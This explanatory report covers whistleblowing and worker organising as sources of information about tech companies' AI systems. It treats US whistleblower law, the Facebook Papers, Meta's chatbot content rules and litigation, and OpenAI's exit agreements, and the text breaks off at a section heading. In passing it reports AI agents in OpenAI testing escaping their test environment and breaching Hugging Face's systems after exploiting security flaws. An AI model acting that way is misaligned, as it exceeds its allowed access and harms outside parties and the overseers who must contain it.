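# Whistleblowing and Worker Organising as Ways to See Inside Technology Companies' AI Systems

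## What insiders know about AI systems, and whom the law lets them tell

Whistleblowing and worker organising are two ways that knowledge about a technology company's AI systems gets out. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. Workers organise when they act together, by signing petitions, striking or forming unions, to press an employer over their pay and conditions or over how the things they build are used. Internal facts often come out during the dispute. Both whistleblowers and organisers include the engineers who train and test AI models and the contractors' staff who label data, rate answers and moderate content.

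A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids punishing a worker for making, provided that its content, its recipient and the worker's belief meet set conditions. A leak is internal information passed to outsiders without permission, whether or not a law protects it. A worker can make a protected disclosure by sending a document to a regulator, but breach their contract by sending the same document to a newspaper.

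### What outside testing misses

Anyone with access to an AI product can send it questions and record the answers, and for some purposes that is enough. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits in which they varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a view of the internals when the auditor was estimating how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. But access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. It seems that outsiders can measure a system fairly well as long as the company is honest about what they are measuring.

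The public can't learn everything it might want to know about an AI system by using it. In a social media feed, for example, the software predicts how likely a user is to click on, comment on or share each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, and sorts the posts by the total. Users see the order but not the weights, and each user sees only one feed. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal (2018) quotes a lawyer who had trouble finding plaintiffs to challenge Facebook tools that let employers aim job adverts only at men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

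Failed tests are just as hard to see. Companies publish results from their own safety tests, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely gives the exact test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Warnings that managers ignored also leave no trace in the product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public knows this because OpenAI published it in a technical report.

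Contracts and labour are harder still to examine from outside. Querying a model will not show which police force or army has bought it and on what terms, or who labelled its training data, for what pay and under what instructions. Even a customer can be denied information. Katyal recounts that when New York's police department decided to replace Palantir's data-analysis software with an IBM product, Palantir refused to hand over a readable version of its data.

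### Who controls the other ways in

Companies do let some outside evaluators look further. These are independent organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims, usually with access the company grants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, reports that developers decide who gets that access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without it risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Brundage and colleagues add that contracts with evaluators are custom-made and mostly invisible to the public, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

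The Hugging Face breach is the starkest example so far. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

Evaluation on a company's terms can still produce unwelcome findings. The evaluator METR (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research and stated publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished material that Anthropic chose to share: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also voluntarily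 gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes.

Brundage and colleagues want deeper audits, in which auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees interviewed by a reviewer may worry about breaching confidentiality agreements they have signed.

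Courts are the one route that a company does not control. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, a judge can order a company to open its files. Katyal describes a New Jersey case in which a court made a breathalyser manufacturer disclose the device's source code. Reviewers found that the software's detection of catastrophic errors was switched off, so it could appear to run correctly while executing invalid code. But someone has to suspect a fault before suing over it, and what a company discloses in court may not become public. Under federal law, judges in trade-secret cases must protect the secrets. In *Polyone Corporation v. Lu et al*, a dispute between manufacturers, the judge tried to leave the arguably secret details out of the published opinion.

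### The case for relying on workers

Katyal's article was an early and influential argument that employees could fill this gap. She begins by explaining that companies turned to trade secrecy to protect their software because Supreme Court decisions had made software patents hard to get and copyright covers only the exact wording of code. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Katyal sees a paradox in this, because nobody can check whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret until the company discloses it, and disclosure may destroy that status.

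Legislators showed little interest in forcing disclosure, so she looked to people who already had the information. Employees in other industries had proved good at correcting the same imbalance of knowledge. In the corporate fraud figures she cites, employee tips led to the first detection in nearly 40 percent of cases, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They consider whistleblower programmes a promising way to uncover breaches of AI regulations, and their cases suggest that such programmes work better when they pay and protect the people who report.

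Under her proposal, an employee who suspects that an algorithm discriminates unlawfully takes the code, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer. Because both have a duty of secrecy, they can investigate without revealing the code to the company's competitors. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), written for people drafting new laws, still cites her article.

Hannah Bloch-Wehba, also a law professor, argues that leaks have already become the main source of crucial information about technology companies for lawmakers, regulators and the public, because the companies are so good at closing off other sources. *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (Bloch-Wehba, 2023) lists their methods: broad non-disclosure agreements (contracts that forbid sharing confidential information), rules on talking to journalists, blocks on seeing colleagues' calendars, and software that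 tracks keystrokes. She wants Congress to write whistleblower protection into every law on technology transparency and into the statute of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told the news outlet Context ahead of a digital rights conference in Costa Rica that privacy laws and labour organising offered the best chance of curbing big technology companies and the main threats from AI. Unlike Katyal's confidential report, organising allows workers to object as a group to a decision that is legal, and to withhold their labour until the company explains or changes it.

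The most serious doubt about whistleblowing as a source of information is that workers disclose selectively, a point Bloch-Wehba (2024) makes in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*. Workers speak up where a statute happens to protect them, so the public may learn more about fraud than about data breaches, and those who speak are disproportionately people who can afford to lose a job. Congress then reacts to the latest scandal instead of inspecting the industry steadily. Bloch-Wehba therefore calls whistleblowing an incomplete source of information, but still a significant one while systematic transparency rules are missing. That seems right. Readers of a leaked file cannot tell what the leaker left out, but companies also choose what to publish about themselves.

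Protecting whistleblowers can also put trade secrets and security at risk. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* supports stronger protection but warns that a law covering every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring someone who had access to them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile states reproduce it. Departing employees sometimes take far more than they need. In one case that Katyal cites, a court remarked that whistleblowing policy does not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of proprietary documents. The usual solution is to send reports to a secure government office. This adequately addresses the security concern, but the public learns nothing unless the office acts or publishes.

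Companies can also respond by letting fewer employees see sensitive material. Katyal quotes a lawyer's point that "individuals cannot disclose if they have no access to the information." She also concedes that source code explains little without the data that runs through it. By that reasoning, a test log or an internal email may be more useful to an outsider than the code.

A last objection, made in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025), is that lawmakers were empowering whistleblowers instead of regulating the technology itself. Whistleblower protection largely depends on regulation, because most whistleblower laws protect people who report that somebody broke a rule, and where few rules cover AI, workers have little they can report with protection.

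### The general law

Most American workers are employed "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them at any time and for any reason that no law forbids. The European Union requires all its member states to give whistleblowers minimum protections, but the United States has no general statute that forbids dismissing someone for whistleblowing. Instead, separate federal statutes protect railway employees who report safety violations, food workers who report breaches of food law, and employees in general who complain to the workplace-safety agency. Whistleblowers in finance have the strongest protections and can also receive rewards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that government employees are better protected than private ones, and private companies build most of the leading AI models.

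State law fills part of the gap. California, home to most leading AI developers, forbids retaliation (dismissal, demotion or other harm done to a worker because of a report) against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to a government agency or inside the company. The Institute for Law and AI considers this the most important existing protection for AI workers, but it does not cover an employee who reports a grave danger that no law forbids. Illinois goes further and protects employees who report a good-faith belief in "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as another exception to the usual rule that a report must concern a violation. Courts in many states will also stop a dismissal that offends a clear "public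 policy", but a worker can seldom predict whether a judge will find one.

Protection from dismissal does not settle whether the company can sue. A non-disclosure agreement gives it a claim for breach of contract. A court may refuse to enforce the agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to be the test case. Trade-secret law gives the company a separate claim, and here Congress made an exception. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an immunity, section 1833(b), to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret if the disclosure meets these conditions:

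- it goes to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney;
- the worker makes it in confidence;
- its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers a court filing made under seal. It extends to contractors and consultants, and employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out loses the right to extra damages and legal fees from a worker who did not get the notice. A suspicion is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. But the immunity covers only trade-secret claims. It does not forbid the company to dismiss the worker or excuse unauthorised access to files.

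In labour law, the National Labor Relations Act protects concerted activity, meaning action that workers take together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union or a law has been broken. According to *Concerted Activity*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, co-workers may take workplace problems to their employer, a government agency or the media. They can lose the protection if they publicly disparage the employer's products without connecting the complaint to a labour dispute. In one case that the NLRB has publicised, a vegetable packing plant fired an engineer for reporting safety concerns that affected other employees. The act would have given the engineer much less protection if the concerns had been about the vegetables. Google's workers later asked the board how far the act protects protests about what a technology company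 sells.

### An engineer with a test log

An invented case shows how these rules fit together. A Californian company sells software that listens to calls from the pendant alarms that elderly people wear and decides which calls reach a human operator. One of its engineers tests the software on 1,000 recorded calls from people who had fallen. It dismisses 40 of them as accidental presses, nearly all from callers who spoke very quietly. The company releases the software anyway. In this example, no law limits such errors, and the company has said nothing false about the product. The engineer has signed a non-disclosure agreement and obtained the test log in the ordinary course of work. A later California statute covers workers at the largest AI developers, but this company is not one of them, so the general law applies.

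The engineer might first show the log to a manager, though the public would learn nothing from this. The company could not sue, because showing the log to someone entitled to see it reveals no secret. It could still dismiss the engineer, because California protects internal reports of violations and there is no violation here. The engineer's best hope would be to persuade a court that the dismissal violated public policy. The engineer would have a much stronger case in Illinois because of that state's "substantial and specific danger" test.

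The engineer is hardly safer going to a regulator. California's statute does not protect them, for the same reason as before. The trade-secret immunity, on its wording, does not either, because the engineer is reporting a danger and does not suspect a violation. Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an employee foresees an incident like the Hugging Face breach and warns the government, and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect that person. If the engineer did come to suspect a breach of some law, the California statute and the immunity could both apply, and a lawyer could examine the log in confidence to see whether the suspicion held up.

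Such a suspicion would not protect an engineer who gave the log to a reporter. Joshua Callington checked suppliers' working conditions for UL, an auditing company, and became a named source for a 2023 *New York Times* article about audits that had missed migrant child labour. UL dismissed him and sued, alleging that he had taken more than 76,000 documents and passed some of them to the newspaper. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois agreed that his statements concerned a matter of public interest. But she held that whistleblower laws, which protect reports to the authorities, did not protect him from liability for giving confidential papers to the press, as Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) explains. This is one trial court's ruling on an early motion, though the judge noted that other courts had ruled similarly. Labour law might protect several engineers who together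 told a reporter that understaffing had made their jobs unsafe, but it offers little protection to one engineer with evidence of a faulty product.

An academic could do more with the log than a reporter could, such as checking the test design, trying the same recordings on competing products and publishing a result that others could repeat. Yet Katyal notes that the trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to academics, journalists, watchdog groups or the general public. A promise of confidentiality would not help, since the recipient must be an official or an attorney. Katyal thinks there may be an argument for extending the immunity if a lawyer or an agency hired the academic as an expert to study the log, though the statute does not provide for this.

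The last possible recipient is a document archive, a public, searchable collection of internal company papers. Its readers could compare the log with other companies' records and cite it decades later, long after a news story had been forgotten. But the engineer has the least legal defence for giving the log to an archive. Publication is the opposite of disclosure "in confidence", and the company could claim to have lost the trade secret altogether, because information that everyone can read is no longer a trade secret. Dismissal and a civil suit are more realistic threats than prison. The federal crime of trade-secret theft carries up to ten years, but it requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and an engineer who gave the log away for nothing could dispute having that intent. The law's protection therefore shrinks as the evidence becomes more open to public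 checking, from confidential reports to officials and lawyers down to a deposit that anyone can read.

Workers who know this look for a violation. If the pendant company had assured investors that every call from a fallen customer reached a human, the log would be evidence that it had misled them, and securities law would protect the engineer who took it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Campaigners have taught technology workers to think this way. AI Now Institute's *How Tech Workers Can Blow the Whistle Workshop* (2021) records a session held that March, with Whittaker among the speakers. The programme in AI Now Institute's *How Tech Workers Can Blow the Whistle* included reasons to go first to the commission, then to Congress, and only afterwards to journalists. Later that year Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave tens of thousands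 of pages of the company's internal documents to all three.

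## Meta: the Facebook Papers and the disclosures that followed

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on its response to political misinformation. Before leaving in May 2021, she secretly copied thousands of pages of internal material by photographing her screen. Much of it came from Workplace, a staff discussion board that closely resembles Facebook, where researchers posted findings and colleagues argued about them. The company renamed itself Meta that October, while newspapers were still publishing what she had copied.

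### Lawyers, regulators, Congress and the press

In AIWI's account, Haugen first contacted a lawyer at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal organisation, who helped her obtain federal whistleblower protection and plan the release. According to PBS's *Could Facebook sue whistleblower Frances Haugen*, she started talking to the Wall Street Journal in December 2020, before she left the company. After she left, her lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave redacted documents to Congress and informed officials in California. The Journal's series began in mid-September 2021, and in early October Haugen revealed her name on television and testified to a Senate subcommittee.

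Other news organisations got the papers through Congress. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* explains that a congressional staffer gave the redacted set to ABC News. Seventeen American news organisations and a separate European group reviewed the same material. NBC San Diego reported that they agreed to start publishing at 7 a.m. Eastern time on 25 October so that every newsroom had time to analyse the documents and question the company.

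The order mattered because the law treats the recipients differently. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor, but it does not mention newspapers. The statute that created the SEC's reward programme protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Haugen's filings therefore gave her a claim to legal protection that going to the Journal alone would not have. The two statutes also explain why her complaints accuse Facebook of misleading investors, since no law forbade it to promote angry posts. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Files More Complaints with SEC*, her lawyers filed two more complaints in February 2022, alleging that the company had also misled investors about its efforts to fight misinformation.

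This protection was incomplete. Epstein Becker Green's *Greg Keating Quoted in The Facebook Whistleblower, Frances Haugen* reports that specialists in whistleblower law thought Haugen was in an uncertain legal position once she spoke publicly. The copies she gave directly to the Journal had the least legal protection. Facebook did not sue her. The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021) notes that few people who leak to journalists end up testifying calmly before Congress. Haugen was also able to take the financial risk, telling the New York Times that she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time and would be fine for the foreseeable future.

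### How the news feed scored a post

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people rather than passive viewing. Outsiders did not know how the company measured such interactions until the Journal described its internal points system in September 2021. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

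Leaving those adjustments aside, suppose the software predicts that one post will get 100 likes and nothing else, and that another will get ten likes and four substantial comments. The first scores 100 and the second 130, so the second appears higher in the feed. Its score is the same whether the comments praise or insult the author.

Facebook's own researchers noticed the consequences, writing in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards attacking opponents, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative. Because the party was estimating its own behaviour, the figure is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it does show that Facebook had heard the complaint from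 people whose job was to follow its feed. NPR's review of the papers, carried by Michigan Public (2021), lists staff warnings to leaders about the company's effects on politics and society among the main findings.

In October 2021 The Washington Post used the papers to reconstruct the history of the angry-face emoji. From 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes, and in 2018 it lowered the weight of all the reactions to four. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts which drew the angry face were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight of all the reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and that September it set the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and an internal analysis found that they were just as active on Facebook as before.

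Facebook's ranking software also favoured posts that it predicted would be reshared through a long chain of users. Facebook removed this factor for political and health content in spring 2020, after false content spread less in tests of the change. Staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, but according to an internal note of the discussion, Zuckerberg was unwilling to do so if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions.

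Facebook replied that partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before it existed and that a ranking change had not caused them. The documents can't settle that question, and the best experiment gives the company some support. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Facebook was running emergency measures against misinformation during the study, which may have made the normal feed milder than usual. The Facebook Papers are much stronger evidence about what Facebook built, what its tests found and which fixes it turned down than about its effect on partisan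 division.

### Cross-check

The Journal's first article was about cross-check, or XCheck, a programme Facebook had created to double-check enforcement decisions that might embarrass the company. When moderators or automatic filters flagged a post by a politician, celebrity or publisher on the programme's lists, the post stayed up pending a review by better-trained staff. Most never got that review. At least 5.8 million users were on the lists in 2020, and some of them were exempt from enforcement altogether. According to an internal summary from that December, rule-breaking posts that cross-check had kept up had been viewed at least 16.4 billion times before they were removed.

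In 2019, the footballer Neymar posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, an accusation he denied. Facebook's normal procedure was to delete such pictures at once. For more than a day, cross-check prevented moderators from removing them, and 56 million people saw them. Staff who reviewed the programme that year wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

Before the leak, the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up and funds to review its content decisions, had asked the company about cross-check. Facebook said the system affected only a small number of decisions. After the leak, the board demanded an explanation and internal documents. In an opinion of December 2022, it found that a decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average, and that the programme was built largely to serve business interests. Meta accepted most of the board's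 recommendations at least in part. The board had privileged access on the company's terms, but it needed a whistleblower's documents to find out that the company's first answer was misleading.

### Selected and misread?

Facebook's general reply was that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions about the company. It argued that staff use Workplace to debate unfinished work, and that not every suggestion deserves to become policy. Zuckerberg told investors that the press consortium was making a coordinated effort to paint a false picture of Facebook.

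Facebook defended itself in most detail over Instagram, which it owns. The Journal had quoted a slide stating that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook published the slides with annotations explaining that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. Some of the research relied on as few as 40 teenagers. On 11 of the 12 problems surveyed, more of the teenage girls who were struggling said that Instagram made them feel better than said it made them feel worse. These are fair corrections to the headlines. They apply much less to the ranking weights or the size of the cross-check lists, which were facts about the company's own systems, not survey results. Facebook could have published the rest of the research to answer the charge that the evidence was selective.

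### From leak to research archive

Academics wanted to judge the documents for themselves. *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021), by researchers at New York University's CSMaP, argued that scholars could identify where Facebook's studies were conclusive, what could be inferred from them and which topics needed more evidence. Researchers would need more than the most striking pages, which journalists had already reported.

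That same month, someone anonymously sent a set of the papers to the Public Interest Tech Lab at Harvard Kennedy School. According to The Journalist's Resource, the set held roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, including chat threads and research, with the earliest from 2016. The lab turned them into FBarchive, a searchable archive that it opened to the public on 18 October 2023. Users must register for a free account.

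The lab anonymised the staff discussions, which protects employees who never chose to become sources but must also make it harder for readers to tell whether a comment came from someone who ran the system or from an employee who wasn't involved. Before the archive opened, New America's *Meta's Missteps* used the Haugen documents to examine how Facebook handled hate speech, illegal content and misinformation, because the press had not reported much of this.

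The news site Gizmodo separately released the documents. Its article *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public* (2021) explains that they needed review mainly for security reasons, because some describe how Facebook detects propaganda, and publishing them whole would have given criminals and spies a guide to evading those controls. A committee of independent experts advised on what to remove and, Gizmodo reported, also considered the privacy of low-level employees and of users who appeared in the company's studies. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues then put the documents online for general readers in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

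Regardless of redaction, both collections contain only what one employee could open and thought worth copying before May 2021. Historians can use them to establish that a test took place or that a manager received a warning, but not to count how often either happened across the company. The collections also contain nothing about the generative AI products that Meta built afterwards.

### What happened to internal research

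In October 2021, while the stories were still coming out, Facebook told employees it would make some Workplace groups on safety and elections private to limit leaks. Four years later, another group of whistleblowers described a more serious change.

Two current and two former employees gave Congress documents about Meta's virtual-reality products, again through Whistleblower Aid, and the Washington Post reported on the documents in September 2025. The employees alleged that about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures, Meta had tightened its rules for research on sensitive topics such as children, politics, race and harassment. The documents recorded suggestions that researchers either involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would keep their communications confidential, or write up findings more vaguely, avoiding terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

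One of the former researchers, Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record of the teenager's claim. He and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division on social issues, including young people's safety.

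The allegation is about what researchers could ask and write down, so the number of approved studies does not address it. If the whistleblowers are right, Haugen's disclosure had the perverse effect of leading the company to produce fewer documents worth leaking. This drawback of relying on leaks is hard to measure from outside, because the evidence would be studies that nobody carried out.

Also in September 2025, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that the company retaliated when he raised the problem. Meta said he had lost his job for poor performance and was distorting his colleagues' work.

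### The chatbot rules

The most revealing leak about Meta's generative AI came from a source who has not been publicly identified. In August 2025 Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which told staff and contractors what behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

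These rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was authentic. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

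Testers could have found individual bad conversations without a leak, and some had, but those conversations might have been malfunctions. Only the document could show that reviewers had written the permission down and that senior staff had approved it. Within two weeks, a senator had opened an investigation, 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety, and Meta had announced that it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

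### Wynn-Williams and the arbitrator

Sarah Wynn-Williams directed global public policy at Facebook until it dismissed her in August 2017. In her memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025, she alleges that the company tracked when teenage girls deleted selfies and showed them adverts for beauty products at that moment, and that it was ready to give the Chinese government access to user data in return for entry to the Chinese market. Meta's spokesman called the book "a mix of old claims and false accusations about our executives" and said that the company had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

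Meta relied on her severance agreement rather than suing her for defamation, where the truth of the book would have been a defence. In *Complaint*, her later lawsuit against the company, Wynn-Williams (2026) says she signed the agreement two weeks after her dismissal because she needed to keep her family's health insurance and recover more than $300,000 in expenses. Its non-disparagement clause forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta, its staff or its products, even when they drew on public facts. Another clause sent disputes to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, usually in closed hearings and with very little chance of appeal.

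Meta filed for emergency relief four days before publication. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that the company would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". Wynn-Williams was not at the hearing; she says Meta had sent the notice to a defunct email address. Gowen had no power over her publisher, which had signed no agreement with Meta, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. But his order forbade her to promote it or to criticise Meta, even if she believed her statements were true.

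She had reported to the SEC in 2024 and to the Justice Department in March 2025, and she testified to the Senate in April 2025. The order allowed statements that the severance agreement permitted, but when Gowen refused to lift it, he suggested that she could not talk informally with legislators because they might repeat what was in the book. Readers of *Careless People* cannot get answers from its author about its evidence.

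Wynn-Williams says that Meta is asking for $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, plus sanctions for public appearances at which she did not mention the company. A Meta lawyer attended one of these appearances and took photographs. At the Hay Festival in May 2026 she sat silently on a panel, and Meta sought further sanctions, partly because the other panellists were its critics. Ortutay (2026) reported in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* that she sued in June, asking a federal court in California to throw out the order. Meta responds that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

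Wynn-Williams has two main legal ways to avoid arbitration. Catherine Fisk, a labour-law scholar at Berkeley, told KQED that an arbitrator cannot override employees' long-standing federal right to criticise their working conditions. That right does not extend to supervisors, which is probably why Wynn-Williams stresses in her complaint that she needed approval to hire staff or spend money. The other is a 2022 law that lets workers avoid arbitration in disputes over sexual harassment. She accuses her former supervisor of harassing her, but Meta says an investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded. Not every suit qualifies under that law. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) describes a judge in New York sending another former Meta employee to arbitration because his suit did not adequately allege that harassment had occurred.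 An engineer whose only complaint was about an unsafe AI model could not use the 2022 law.

PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, believes that technology companies widely use such clauses to suppress information of public interest. The order against Wynn-Williams was still in force when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* recounts that she had to avoid speaking directly about her own book. Maitlis (2026) reports in *Emily Maitlis's diary* that Wynn-Williams told the audience she was scared even to be there, in the week that the British government moved to restrict some non-disclosure agreements.

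### What the courts have opened

Lawsuits have since made internal Meta material public without a whistleblower. In November 2025 a court filing by school districts suing social media companies described Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing it, and one employee compared this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. In January 2026 Reuters reported on documents from New Mexico's case against Meta, which showed that safety staff had objected to chatbots that could have romantic conversations with minors.

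Former employees helped juries understand such papers. Arturo Béjar, once an engineering director, had written to Zuckerberg in October 2021 about a survey in which roughly one in eight Instagram users under 16 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. *Bejar can testify in Meta trial, US judge says* (Swift, 2026) calls him a "star witness" in three trials against Meta. Before a later trial, in a case brought by 29 states, Meta tried to exclude him because he had deleted messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports that the judge called this a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness". Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026) adds that she warned the jury might be told to draw an inference against the states from the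 deletions. Deleting messages to protect other people can therefore damage the case a whistleblower is helping.

Béjar testified on 19 August 2026 that Zuckerberg had created a culture that made it "practically impossible" to deliver safety features, as NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports. A week later Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims by 52 states and territories. Mishcon de Reya's *Meta's $18 billion settlement* discusses this alongside two jury verdicts from earlier in the year. A California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing platforms harmful to young people, and a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion for lying to the public about data privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data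 Privacy Trial*.

A smaller ruling may matter more to future researchers inside the company. In October 2025, a trial judge in Washington, D.C. held that attorney-client privilege did not protect certain communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised staff on research into teenagers' wellbeing. The judge found reason to think that the advice was meant to hide evidence and limit the company's liability. Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* reports that Meta has also failed to overturn orders to disclose communications about its research on young users. If other courts agree, companies will no longer be able to rely on involving a lawyer to keep unwelcome studies secret.

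## OpenAI: the exit agreements of 2024 and the dismissals of 2026

Meta gave Sarah Wynn-Williams a payout when she signed away her right to criticise the company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was harsher: until May 2024, departing staff who refused to sign away that right risked losing pay they had already earned. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs, which included talking to outside evaluators.

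### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled the holder to a share of future profits. The units vested gradually, meaning that employees earned full rights to them over time. Vested pay normally belongs to the employee even after they leave. Because OpenAI was privately owned, staff could sell their units only in tender offers, which were sales that the company organised from time to time.

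In May 2024 the news site Vox reported what happened when somebody resigned:

1. OpenAI sent the employee a letter explaining that they had to sign a general release, a document giving up legal claims against the company, within 60 days to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days.
2. The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date, so anyone who signed gave up criticising OpenAI for life.
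3. The person signing also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed.
4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose the units. When one former employee hired a lawyer and objected, OpenAI warned instead that people who did not sign might be shut out of future tender offers, which would leave them holding units they could not sell.

An ordinary non-disclosure agreement covers confidential facts. OpenAI's clause also covered opinions, so a former researcher who thought one of the company's published safety reports was poor could not say so. Because departing employees also promised to keep the clause secret, outsiders did not know that a complaint might cost a former employee millions of dollars. When someone who had worked on safety left without comment, outsiders could easily assume that the person had nothing to complain about.

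### Kokotajlo's refusal and the company's reversal

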